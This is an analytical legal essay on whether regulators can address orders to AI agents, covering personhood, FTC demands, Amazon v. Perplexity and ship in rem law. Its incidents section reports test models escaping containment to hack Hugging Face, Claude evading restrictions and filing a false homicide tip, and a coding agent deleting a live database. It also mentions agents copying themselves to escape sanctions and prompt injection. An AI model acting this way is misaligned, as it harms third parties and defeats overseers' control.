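# Whether an AI agent can be an addressee of regulatory orders

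## What it takes to address an order to someone

Regulators deal with companies and people partly through general rules and partly through regulatory orders, which are binding instructions to particular recipients, for example to hand over documents, test a product or stop a practice. An order's addressee is whoever the law obliges to obey it, usually a person, a company or a public body. The addressee is in breach if the order is not carried out. AI agents now book travel, make payments and change business records with little supervision. Could a regulator address an order to the software itself, and how would that affect the responsibility of whoever runs it?

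### The agent and the people behind it

An AI agent is a software system built on an AI model that acts towards a goal without a person approving each step. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), finds no consensus on a definition, only common features such as planning and acting over several steps. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) extends the term to robots, vehicles, groups of agents and copies that an agent makes of itself.

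Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, gives an example of the open-ended tasks that set agents apart from chatbots. A user tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months, starting from $100,000. A chatbot would reply with advice, while an agent would have to choose the goods, list them and spend the money, and the user might learn the details afterwards or never.

An agent usually involves several parties. The developer built the model or the agent. The operator runs the agent and sets its task. A user makes requests of it within the operator's limits, though someone who runs an assistant at home for private errands is both operator and user. IMDA lists more roles, including separate ones for the companies that supply the platform and the tools, and notes that one organisation can fill several of them.

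The company that sells an agent is often not the company that trained the model inside it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) documented 30 prominent agents as they stood at the end of 2025 and found that nearly all depended on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families. One of the 30, HubSpot's Breeze, lets business customers assemble agents from templates. The finished agent is partly HubSpot's work and partly the customer's, and neither can fully see or control what the other contributed. A regulator who asks whose agent it is may therefore get two or three answers that are all partly true.

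### Three kinds of order

If a dairy's cheese has made people ill, the food-safety authority might tell the dairy to test every batch from now on. This is a compliance obligation, which lets the recipient carry on but requires it to change how it operates. The authority might demand last year's test results, which is an information request, or tell the dairy to stop selling the cheese, which is a cease order.

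Unlike all three, a general law on food hygiene applies to every dairy, including those unknown to the authority. EU law makes this distinction in Article 288 of the treaty, on EUR-Lex, under which a regulation has general application, while a decision that specifies its addressees binds only them. The distinction is slightly different in the US *Administrative Procedure Act*, which, in the National Archives' text, defines an "order" as an agency's final disposition of a matter other than rule making and allows a "rule" to have only "particular applicability". Under that definition, a demand for documents halfway through an investigation is probably not an order, although it can bind its recipient. "Regulatory order" is a broader term that covers all three instructions to the dairy.

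A general law can apply to an agent that no one has identified in advance, but an order has to reach its recipient before it can have any effect. This difference matters a good deal for AI agents. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) makes the related point that agents taking real-world actions will either comply with the law or violate it, whatever their legal status. The paper is about conduct, which can be lawful or unlawful even if no one has notified the agent.

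### Addressee, target, executor

When a food authority bans a dairy company's cheese, the company is the addressee of the order, the cheese is the target (the thing the order is about), and the people who take it off the shelves are the executors. If a warehouse worker forgets a pallet, the company is in breach.

An order's addressee can be different from its target. *Legal Instruments of the EU (Others)*, an entry in the Max-EuP 2012 encyclopedia, mentions decisions in which the European Commission requires a member state to reclaim financial aid. Such a decision targets the aid but is addressed to the state. A company may well end up paying the money back, but it is not the addressee of the Commission's order.

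An AI agent could fill any of these roles. It is the target when a regulator tells a company to switch its agent off. It is the executor when the company passes the instruction on and the agent stops. It would be the addressee only if the law obliged the agent itself to stop, so that the agent was in breach if it carried on. People confuse these roles when they talk of a regulator "shutting down an AI". They also confuse them when they infer from an agent's response to a stop command that it can receive orders, since a lift responds to stop commands too.

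In a harder, invented case, a software firm builds a trading agent and licenses it to an investment fund. The fund connects the agent to its brokerage account and tells it to earn as much as it can within a fixed limit on losses. Nobody at either firm mentions manipulation. Some weeks later, the agent is placing large bids for a thinly traded share, which push the price up. It then sells shares that the fund already holds and cancels the bids before anyone can accept them. The market regulator wants records of the bids and the instructions behind them, a change in how the agent bids, and a halt to its trading in the meantime.

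The fund has the account statements and the text of the task, and the software firm may have the agent's logs. The fund can rewrite the task, the software firm can alter the agent, and the broker can cut the connection without either of them. A regulator could address all three orders to the fund and treat the agent purely as a target, or it could try to name the agent as the addressee.

Existing market rules are poorly suited to AI agents that place bids. According to *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026), large numbers of sophisticated agents could learn to evade safeguards against manipulation that legislators designed for human traders, and concepts such as intent don't carry over simply. A penalty for past bids would raise the question of what the agent intended, which an instruction about its next bid might avoid.

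### Personhood as a bundle of rights and duties

The first objection to naming an AI agent in an order is that the agent is not a legal person, meaning an entity that the law treats as able to hold rights, owe duties, or both. The objection describes current law correctly. *Operational Agency* (2026) describes AI as property, with no rights, duties or direct liability. Idaho and Utah have declared by statute that AI is not a legal person (Ning and Ding, *Beyond Tools and Persons*, 2026). Novelli, Floridi and Sartor, in *AI as Legal Persons*, expect that courts will not treat AI as a legal person unless legislators act.

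Legislators could, however, give an AI agent some of the legal roles of a person without giving it all of them. Novelli and colleagues contrast two readings of legal personhood. On the narrow reading, a single right or duty is enough, so any animal or tree that the law protects would be a person. On the broader reading, personhood is a cluster of legal roles: owning property, making contracts, suing, and answering for wrongs. Adults of sound mind have the standard set, and other persons have parts of it. Children are persons but generally can't make contracts on their own. Corporations can make contracts and sue, but they can't marry and don't have data protection rights under EU law.

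In *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences* (2019), the legal theorist Visa Kurki uses a thought experiment to show why it is awkward to say that holding a single right makes something a legal person. Suppose a legislature bans cruelty to household robots because people believe the robots feel pain. The robots may now hold a right, but people can still own them, and Kurki doubts that anyone should call them legal persons on that basis.

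If legal personhood is a bundle of rights and duties, a legislature can impose the duties on an entity without granting it the rights. Kurki calls the result "purely onerous" legal personhood. His precedent is American slavery, under which the law held enslaved people criminally responsible while classing them as non-persons. The precedent shows that a legal system can do this, but it is no reason to do so. More recently, *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) uses a milder term, "legal actor", for an entity that has duties but no entitlements. Maritime law, which lets a court proceed against a ship, and company law, which binds an entity without a body, are the usual evidence that the law can be flexible about whom or what it applies to.

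Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, take the unbundling furthest. They would ask which obligations it is useful to assign to an AI, regardless of what it "really" is. An AI could then have a bundle such as "sanctionability without suffrage", in which it can be sanctioned but cannot vote. They also want the bundle to be addressable, meaning that others must be able to identify the entity, communicate with it and impose consequences on it.

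Lacking rights therefore does not logically prevent an agent from being an addressee, but it does create practical problems. An agent that cannot own property cannot pay a fine. An agent with duties but no standing could not contest a mistaken order, so someone else would have to contest it.

### Six tests

Whether an order to a given recipient would work comes down to six questions:

1. Does the law let the authority name this recipient?
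2. Can the authority identify the recipient?
3. Can the authority notify it?
4. Can the recipient comply?
5. Can the authority sanction or stop it if it does not?
6. Who remains answerable?

Whom an authority can name in an order depends on the statute that gives the authority its power. The Administrative Procedure Act defines "person" as including individuals, partnerships, corporations, associations and other organisations. The word "including" leaves the list open, but nothing on it resembles software, and a lawyer would struggle to persuade a court that an AI trading agent is an "organization". A legislature could settle the matter by amending the definition.

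**Identification** is difficult because software is easy to copy. If the fund runs twenty copies of the trading agent and three of them place the suspicious bids, the regulator has to decide whether it is dealing with one agent, three or twenty. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that law will have to act on AIs themselves, through duties, licences and confiscation, and that when an AI behaves badly the sanction must fall on that AI, "not something else". Current products offer few ways to identify them. Staufer and colleagues found that only 7 of the 30 agents they studied published stable technical identifiers that let a website recognise them, while 6 presented themselves as ordinary browser traffic. For 21, they found no documented practice of disclosing by default that the agent was an AI. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its web requests cryptographically, and such a signature proves which product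 sent a request but not whose copy sent it.

**Notification** of a person or company happens through service, the formal delivery after which the recipient counts as notified. An agent with an inbox can receive a message, but agents on the open web keep encountering text disguised as instructions. Attackers use such text to hijack them, a technique known as prompt injection. Seven of the 30 agents in the index by Staufer and colleagues had documented defences against it. A well-defended agent ignores commands from strangers, including those from a regulator that has not proved its identity.

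The abilities an agent needs to comply depend on the order. To hand over records, the trading agent needs access to them and permission to release them. To bid differently from now on, it has to retain the instruction, which would be lost if it restarted with an empty memory. To halt, it must stop placing bids and withdraw any still open. IMDA distinguishes an agent's autonomy, how freely it decides, from its action-space, what its tools and permissions let it do. An agent can have a lot of autonomy and still be unable to carry out an order. Whether it understands the order in some inner sense probably matters less. Kurki argues that for contracts it is enough if others can rely on the AI to adjust its future behaviour, and the same reasoning seems to apply to orders.

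Opinions diverge most on sanctions. Blycha and colleagues doubt that the law can readily enforce anything against a system with no body to imprison and no feelings to influence. Kurki replies in effect that feelings aren't needed, because an agent built to pursue a goal can take into account that being disabled would defeat the goal, and avoid conduct likely to get it disabled. This assumes that the agent reasons about consequences and can't escape the sanction. Leibo and colleagues point out that a sanctioned agent might copy itself and acquire new credentials, much as the owners of an indebted company close it and open another.

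An authority can stop an agent by force without making it an addressee, just as it can seize property without making the property an addressee. Even so, the controls for stopping agents are mostly held by private parties. Staufer and colleagues found a documented way for users to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents. Four had no documented stop option despite running autonomously, and on some business platforms the only option was to stop every agent at once.

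**Answerability** concerns whether others remain responsible once the agent has a duty. IMDA holds that organisations and humans remain accountable for what their agents do. In *Moffatt v Air Canada*, a Canadian case that Blycha and colleagues recount, the airline argued that its chatbot was in effect a separate legal entity responsible for its own statements. The tribunal called the submission "remarkable" and rejected it. Critics of AI personhood fear that a change in the law would let that argument succeed. Ning and Ding cite the phrase "responsibility laundering" for people's use of an autonomous proxy to avoid responsibility.

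Leibo and colleagues worry that if only a human or a company can receive an order, there may be no one to address it to. The owner may die, hide behind shell companies, or plead that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did. This problem doesn't arise in the trading case, because the fund is easy to find. If an order to the agent released the fund from its own duties, the fund could keep the profits and start a new copy of the agent the next day. If the fund stayed fully answerable, the regulator would have to explain what naming the agent had added.

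## Current practice: the agent incidents of 2026 and the orders that followed

When AI agents got into other people's computer systems in 2026, US authorities sent their demands to the companies running the agents, OpenAI and Anthropic. These companies were easy to find because they had disclosed the main incidents themselves.

### What the agents did

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and code. OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards for the test, an internal evaluation called ExploitGym. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model not yet released, and they went to "extreme lengths" to obtain the solution to the test. *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini,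 2026) reports that the models left a secure test environment and hacked Hugging Face to cheat. Once inside, they gained higher access rights and moved from system to system.

Nine days later, Anthropic disclosed that some of its models, including Mythos 5, had also gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), the company explained that the test environment was still connected to the internet after a misunderstanding with a testing partner.

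For regulatory orders, it would matter whether the models would have behaved differently had they known that the systems were real. Anthropic tried to find out by editing the transcript of one incident to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation. Anthropic's *Alignment assessment cybersecurity incidents* reports that Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still attacked. But it also reports that the models kept to the exercise, did not hide evidence and in some cases tried to stop the task. Anthropic thinks such attacks are unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to carry out a cyberattack. Anthropic is judging its own product here, although it did publish the transcript.

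Anthropic's next report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, came out on 9 October and described less dramatic behaviour on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude ran into a restriction and found a way past it. Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*, describes two of the cases. On a government website that Anthropic did not name, Claude submitted forms when it should have stopped before submitting them. In the other case, on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to make up example tasks for randomly selected webpages and then perform them. One page was a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, where the model indicated on a form that it might have information about a killing.

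A spam filter caught an AI model's false tip about an unsolved Philadelphia homicide before it reached detectives, according to Associated Press' *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026). CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* gives 7 October as the date Anthropic notified the police, 81 days after the incident. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic considered the overall impact of the incidents minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

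A much faster incident occurred in April at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts how a coding agent there had a problem with its login credentials, found an access token in an unrelated file, and used it to delete a storage volume that held the company's live database. The backups were lost as well. All this took about nine seconds, so no regulator could have intervened in time, no matter whom it addressed an order to.

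### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers by the end of September. The Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers* calls this the first official US enforcement action to examine rogue AI agents. A senior official said that the FTC had been concerned about the companies before the attack on Hugging Face, but that the attack made the matter more urgent.

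On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a type of subpoena (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). Each demand ran to more than 50 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of Curi's account, *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). The FTC asked for documents about security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. OpenAI promised to "engage constructively" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*). Twelve days after sending the demands, the FTC told Anthropic executives to testify (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

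All of these are information requests addressed to companies and executives, and the agents' behaviour is part of their subject. The FTC Act leaves little room for addressing such a request to an agent. It allows the agency to serve the demand on a "person" who may have relevant material, and an AI model does not fit its definition of a person, which covers a human being, a partnership, a corporation, an association "or other legal entity".

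A regulator can request information from a party that is not at fault. The FTC also planned to demand information from METR, a research group that Anthropic and OpenAI had used for independent investigations of their incidents. Nobody had accused METR of hacking, but it probably had useful records.

The agent at PocketOS wrote a confession that listed the principles it had violated. An investigator could not rely on such a confession alone, because a language model can write a fluent account of its conduct whether or not the account is accurate. The investigator would still have to check it against the logs, which the company holds.

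### Ferguson's position

Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, had already rejected the idea that agents are independent actors. Brinsa quotes him as saying at a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September that he would keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". In *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, Zweifel-Keegan reports him saying that if "someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it," people would not ask what to do about the tool. Ferguson suspected companies of describing agents in human terms to shield themselves from liability for outcomes the companies had caused.

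Ferguson also claimed that when AI companies had said a system slipped out of human control, the audit trails later showed the system doing what someone had told it to do. This fits the incidents only partly. OpenAI did set its models a task and reduce their safeguards, but Hugging Face was not part of the exercise. The agent at PocketOS broke explicit safety rules, and Claude submitted forms that it was supposed to leave unsubmitted.

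Brinsa has a better argument for the same conclusion. An agent's authority includes its access as well as its instructions, and PocketOS had left a token that could delete live data where the agent could find it. The agent disobeyed its instructions without exceeding its access. The Hugging Face incident is a harder case for this argument, because the models obtained access that nobody had meant to give them. Even so, OpenAI chose the task, removed safeguards and relied on a test environment that failed to contain the models. That seems enough to justify addressing an order to OpenAI, whether or not the models "did as they were told".

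Ferguson's position is less clear when the developer and the operator are different companies. In 2024, as an ordinary commissioner, he dissented from the FTC's case against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could generate fake consumer reviews. According to Brinsa, he thought a provider should be liable for a product with lawful uses only if it knew, or had reason to know, that the recipient would use it to break the law. The FTC set aside its order against Rytr in December 2025. The dissent does not contradict the remarks in Austin, since OpenAI and Anthropic were running their own agents in their own tests. But its reasoning would support holding an investment fund responsible for the trading agent it licenses from a software firm, and the software firm might escape responsibility.

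Ferguson's remarks are also not law. As Brinsa notes, no rule, statute or court decision stands behind them.

### The gap in hacking law

The FTC can treat an agent as a company's tool under consumer protection law, but US hacking law fits agents less well. The main federal statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), applies only when a person intentionally accesses a computer. OpenAI presumably did not intend to break into Hugging Face, and a court would not know how to treat the intentions of GPT-5.6 Sol. Zweifel-Keegan reports that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate subcommittee that hacking laws are not well equipped to handle the acts of autonomous agents. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) also finds that existing law may have no clear-cut answer.

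The White House would rather rely on lawsuits than on new rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). But Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill that would make agents' operators and developers criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Neither approach would hold the agent itself liable.

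This gap mostly affects punishment for what has already happened. An authority that orders a company to hand over its logs or disconnect a test environment from the internet does not have to prove that anyone intended a break-in.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

In March 2026 a US court ordered a company to keep its agent out of an online shop. The order was an injunction in a private lawsuit and did not come from a regulator, but it had the effect of a cease order.

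Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser named Comet, whose built-in Assistant can find and buy products for the user. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products were not authorised to interact with the Amazon store. Perplexity declined to add a "user-agent string", a line of text that identifies software to a website. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), the string would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and a similar Californian law.

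The district court granted the injunction on 9 March. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the court reasoned that Amazon had not authorised Perplexity's access, even though Amazon's customers had allowed the Assistant into their own accounts. The order barred Perplexity from enabling Comet users to take the Assistant into the store. It was therefore addressed to Perplexity, although its target was the Assistant's access to Amazon. Under the federal rules of civil procedure, an injunction also binds a party's "agents" if they have actual notice of it, but the rules use the word in its older sense of people or firms that act for someone else.

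The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit first suspended the injunction and then, on 4 August, vacated it. The court thought Amazon was unlikely to win its CFAA claim, because it is the user who accesses Amazon's computers, with the Assistant's help. According to the court, as quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. The court wrote that the Assistant "cannot operate wholly independently".

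Retail Insight Network's *US court overturns Amazon injunction* reports that the judges limited their ruling to the facts before them and set no general principles about agentic AI. They sent the case back for further proceedings, according to eMarketer's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites*. The ruling lifted the injunction against Perplexity but did not end the lawsuit.

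The district court treated Perplexity as the visitor to Amazon, while the appeals court treated the customer as the visitor. Neither court gave the Assistant that role. This disagreement complicates matters for regulators because the party who legally performs an act may not be the one best able to stop it. Perplexity can change the Assistant for all users because the instructions come from its servers. A regulator that could address only the users would need a very large number of orders. If a similar agent ran entirely on users' own computers, there might be no server to switch off.

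### What the written rules provide

The European Union's AI Act also addresses people and organisations. It puts duties on "providers", who develop AI systems or models and place them on the market, and on "deployers", who use AI systems in their work. These are roughly the developers and operators of an agent. The Act defines each as "a natural or legal person, public authority, agency or other body", where "agency" means a government office.

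The Act provides for all three kinds of regulatory order. Under Article 91, the European Commission can request documents and information from the provider of a general-purpose model, the type of model most agents run on. Under Article 93, it can request that the provider comply with its obligations, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has had these enforcement powers since August 2026. National authorities can require companies to correct or withdraw AI systems.

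The Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, are among the last to take effect and deal more directly with how an agent is run day to day. A deployer must keep the system's logs, suspend its use if it appears to present a risk, and assign competent people to oversee it. The provider must design the system so that a person can interrupt it, for example with a stop button. These duties all fall on companies, and the system at most responds to a stop command.

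Because providers abroad are hard to reach, the Act also requires a company outside the EU that offers a general-purpose model there to appoint an authorised representative in the EU. Authorities can address the representative in addition to the company or instead of it. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt unless the model poses a systemic risk. The exemption spares volunteers a burden but leaves some models without a representative for authorities to contact.

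The US state laws against AI personhood go further. Idaho's 2022 statute bars personhood for AI, animals, inanimate objects and elements of the environment. North Dakota excluded AI from its general definition of "person" in 2023. Utah's 2024 law forbids government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI.

Ohio's House Bill 469, as introduced in 2025, would declare AI systems non-sentient, deny them legal personhood and bar them from serving as company directors or managers. It would make owners or users responsible for harm an AI system causes, while developers could be liable for product defects. By contrast, Delaware's draft law would let an AI agent run a company.

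The effect of these laws depends on whether having a single legal duty makes an AI agent a legal person. If it does, Utah's government bodies cannot recognise an agent as the addressee of an order. Otherwise, a later statute could perhaps impose a single duty on agents without conflicting with the ban. A state legislature can also repeal its own law, and a state's definition of "person" does not control the definitions in federal statutes. For now, however, a state official in Idaho or Utah who named an agent in an order would risk a legal challenge.

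### The case for addressing companies, and its limit

An order to a company does well on most of the six tests. The statutes let authorities name companies. OpenAI and Anthropic are easy to identify and serve, and they have lawyers who can contest a mistaken demand. They hold the logs, set the agents' permissions and can disconnect a test environment. They also have money to lose. Because the company is the addressee, it has no second party to shift the duty to.

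The incidents also give a practical reason not to rely on the agents. A regulator's message to an agent would be one more restriction, and Claude got past most of the restrictions described in Anthropic's October report. Mythos 5 carried on after acknowledging that it might be doing real harm. However, some of Anthropic's models did try to stop, and how models behave in a hacking exercise is a poor guide to how an agent would treat an authenticated order that its developer had trained it to obey. Even so, a regulator would take a considerable risk by relying on the agent alone.

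Compliance is the weaker point, because a company can promise to contain its agents and then fail to do so. Containment failed in OpenAI's test environment, for example. The order still has some use in such a case, because the authority can penalise the company for the breach. Ferguson's emphasis on audit trails adds a further incentive to comply. Zweifel-Keegan expects companies to need logs showing who authorised a task, what permissions the agent had and what limits applied. Without such logs, a company's claim that the agent acted alone will be hard to believe.

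However, this practice depends on the authority being able to find an operator or developer. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI was the developer, the operator and the owner of the test environment. Someone who downloads an open model, rents a server under a false name and starts an agent is harder to find, which is why some scholars want agents to carry identification or appear in a register. The authority may know who developed the model, but the developer may have no means of stopping a copy on someone else's machine.

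Outsiders may be unable to identify an agent's operator, even a well-known one. The Philadelphia police connected the false tip to Anthropic only because the company told them about it, almost twelve weeks later. If it hadn't, they would have had a message in a spam folder and no idea whom to ask about it.

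## Ships: suing and arresting the vessel

When a foreign ship rams a pier, the port, like the Philadelphia police, may not know who is behind it, because the owner on paper could be a shell company on another continent. But the ship is still in the harbour, and maritime law lets the port sue it. Lawyers call this an action in rem (against a thing), as opposed to an action in personam (against a person). Leibo and colleagues use the ship as their main precedent for dealing with AI agents that have no traceable owner.

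### From collision to auction

In the United States, the procedure is set out in the Supplemental Rules for admiralty cases, part of the Rules of Civil Procedure. Rule C covers how an action in rem begins, and *Rule E. Actions in Rem and Quasi in Rem* mostly covers what happens to the ship.

When a ship hits another vessel through negligence, the victim gains a maritime lien, a claim secured on the ship itself. According to *The China*, a U.S. Supreme Court decision from the December 1868 term, the lien arises at the moment of the collision and stays with the ship even if the owner sells it. The victim does not need to possess the ship, but must enforce the lien in court and can lose it by waiting too long.

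To enforce the lien, the victim files a complaint against the ship and asks the court for an arrest warrant. The complaint must be detailed enough for the other side to start investigating and prepare a reply. The warrant is valid only within the court's district, so the ship must be arrested there.

A marshal, an officer of the federal courts, then takes the ship into custody. If taking custody is impracticable, the marshal attaches a copy of the papers to a conspicuous part of the ship and leaves another with whoever is in charge. The marshal can also ask customs officials not to clear the ship for departure.

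The papers served on the ship are meant for people to read. Under Rule E, anyone who claims an interest in the ship is entitled to a prompt hearing, at which the plaintiff must justify the arrest. The rule's drafters added this guarantee in 1985 to satisfy constitutional due process. If the ship stays under arrest, the plaintiff must also publish notice of the case so that unknown owners and creditors can come forward.

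Owners usually come forward, because an idle ship loses money every day. They post security, typically a bond or an insurer's guarantee, and the ship sails while the lawsuit continues against the security. The U.S. Supreme Court's *The Palmyra* (1827) describes it as "a mere substitute for the thing itself". If nobody posts security, the court can have the ship sold and the proceeds paid into court. It can order the sale before judgment if the ship is deteriorating, costs too much to keep, or has been in custody for an unreasonably long time.

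The parties can agree on the amount of security. If they can't, the court sets it at the claim plus interest and costs, up to a ceiling. The ceiling is twice the claim or the appraised value of the ship, whichever is smaller. Suppose a ship worth $8 million damages a pier, and compare a moderate claim with a very large one:

| In millions of dollars | Moderate claim | Large claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | 3.0 | 12.0 |
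| Interest and costs | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Claim with interest and costs | 3.3 | 13.0 |
| Twice the claim | 6.0 | 24.0 |
| Value of the ship | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Security | 3.3 | 8.0 |

For the moderate claim, the ceiling is $6 million, twice the claim. It has no effect here because it would limit the security only if interest and costs exceeded the claim itself. Some courts require larger bonds. Local Rule 10.03 of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri sets the bond in certain cases at double the amount claimed or the value of the property, whichever is smaller, which would be $6 million here.

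The large claim is $5 million more than the ship is worth. The port can try to recover the rest from the owner in personam only if the owner is personally liable. In *Homer Ramsdell Transportation Company v. La Compagnie Générale Transatlantique* (1901), the U.S. Supreme Court held that at common law a shipowner is not liable for damage caused solely by a pilot whom the law forced the ship to take. If such a pilot alone caused the damage, the port would have the $8 million and a claim against the pilot, who is unlikely to have $5 million. If nobody posted security and the ship sold for only $6.5 million at auction, the port would get even less, and it might have to share the money with unpaid crew and other creditors.

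### Why judges treated the ship as the offender

The early American cases were about piracy. The Palmyra was an armed brig with a Spanish commission, and a US warship captured it in 1822 after its crew had plundered other vessels. Under a statute of 1819, courts could condemn any ship from which someone had made a piratical attack. The brig's lawyers objected that no court had convicted anyone of piracy. The Supreme Court held that no conviction was needed, because in these proceedings the thing is "primarily considered as the offender". Congress had not provided any personal punishment for some of the acts that the statute covered, so requiring a conviction would have made it impossible to condemn a ship for them. The claimants still got the brig back, because the judges disagreed about the facts.

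The court also held that a case against a ship is independent of any criminal case against a person, so condemning the ship does not protect its crew from prosecution. This is relevant to the concern that naming an AI agent in an order would release its operator from responsibility.

In the U.S. Supreme Court case *United States v. Brig Malek Adhel* (1844), the government admitted that the ship's owners were innocent. They had sent the brig from New York on an ordinary trading voyage to the Pacific in June 1840, with a cannon on board, as was usual. Over the next weeks, its captain, Joseph Nunez, attacked or stopped five other ships for reasons that remained unclear. One lawyer suggested madness, but the court saw "too much method" in his conduct. The crew finally told the American consul in Bahia, and a US warship seized the brig.

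The court condemned the brig but returned the cargo to the same innocent owners. Justice Joseph Story explained that admiralty courts treat the vessel as the offender "from the necessity of the case", because there is no other adequate way to suppress the wrong or compensate the victim. He quoted an earlier opinion by Chief Justice John Marshall, who conceded that inanimate matter cannot commit an offence. Marshall thought a ship is different because the crew sets it in motion and the master guides the crew, so the ship "acts and speaks by the master".

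*The China* extended this reasoning to an ordinary accident. In July 1863 the British steamship China was leaving New York with a licensed pilot whom state law required the master to take. The pilot's gross negligence caused the steamship to hit and sink a brig, the Kentucky. The owners argued that they should not have to pay for the mistakes of a man whom the state had forced on them. English courts would have agreed, since in England the ship was liable only if its owners were. The Supreme Court nevertheless held the ship liable. It reasoned that a remedy against the pilot alone would often be "a mere delusion", and that the larger the loss, the less likely he could pay.

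Oliver Wendell Holmes, who later joined the Supreme Court, doubted that the rule began for such practical reasons. In *The Common Law* (1881), he imagined a leased ship whose master, hired by the lessee, causes a collision. The owner had no control over the ship and is not personally liable, yet the victim can have the ship sold. Holmes pointed out that nobody would treat a hired horse and wagon this way if the customer ran someone down. He accepted that a ship is convenient security against foreigners, and that this had helped the practice survive. But he traced the practice to a much older habit of blaming the thing that did the harm, and he thought the odd rules of maritime law became consistent only if one supposed the law had treated the ship as having a personality.

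An AI agent is arguably a better fit for the role of offender than a ship, since the software selects the harmful action and there may be no person directing it. But Story and the later court gave reasons that had little to do with who selected the action. They wanted something valuable that a court could seize if the people involved were absent, innocent or poor. An agent could deserve the blame without giving a court anything valuable to seize.

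### The owner behind the ship

Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) take the opposing view in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* They argue that an action in rem gives the court authority to decide who gets an object when its owner is absent or unknown, and that the decision binds everyone with an interest in the object. On this view, the ship is not really the defendant, and the action does not make it responsible for anything. They point out that the US government has also sued 422 casks of wine and a consignment of "Shoo-Fly Powders for Drunkenness", and nobody concludes that such goods have legal standing.

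England's highest court took a similar position in *The Indian Grace (No 2)*. According to Lloyd's Maritime Law Newsletter's *Republic of India v India Steamship Co Ltd*, the Indian Grace had loaded munitions in Sweden for India when a fire broke out in a hold. The cargo owners sued in India, claiming against the shipping company for the part of the cargo that never arrived, then brought an action in rem in England for damage to all of it.

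An English statute of 1982 prevents a claimant who has won a judgment abroad from suing the same party again on the same claim. The cargo owners argued that they had sued two different parties, a company in India and a ship in England. In October 1997 the House of Lords rejected this argument, holding that, for the purposes of the statute, an action in rem is an action against the ship's owners. English judges had been moving toward this view for a century. Casemine lists *The Dictator* (1892), under which an action in rem also becomes an action in personam once the owners appear in court, and *The Tervaete* (1922), which describes the action as a means of making owners meet their personal liability.

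The idea of a guilty ship looks especially strained in this case because the claimants served their English claim on the Indian Endurance, a different ship owned by the same company as the one that had carried the munitions. English law allows this for many claims, which makes very little sense if the ship is the wrongdoer but is reasonable as a way to put pressure on an owner.

The House of Lords' view also has a difficulty. A maritime lien survives the sale of the ship, so a buyer who had nothing to do with a collision can lose the ship because of it. If the action is really against the owner, it is hard to say what this owner has done. Lord Steyn, who gave the leading speech, set maritime liens aside. The Supreme Court's cases and Holmes explain them more easily.

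On the English view, suing an AI agent with a known operator would be a roundabout way of suing the operator. On the American view, the agent could be liable even when the operator is not, as the China was when its owners were blameless. But neither view implies that a ship can take instructions.

### Who receives the commands

A ship can be a defendant without being the addressee of an order. When a court arrests a ship, it acts on the ship rather than ordering it to do anything, and the ship cannot disobey. If the master sails away despite the arrest, the court can punish the master and perhaps the company, and it can send the marshal after the ship.

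Ship regulation works the same way. Countries inspect foreign ships that call at their ports, a practice known as port state control, and can detain unsafe ones. Suppose an inspector boards a cargo ship in Rotterdam and asks the master for its safety certificates and the records of its last lifeboat drill. The inspector then tests the equipment and finds that the emergency fire pump doesn't start and one lifeboat is stuck in its frame.

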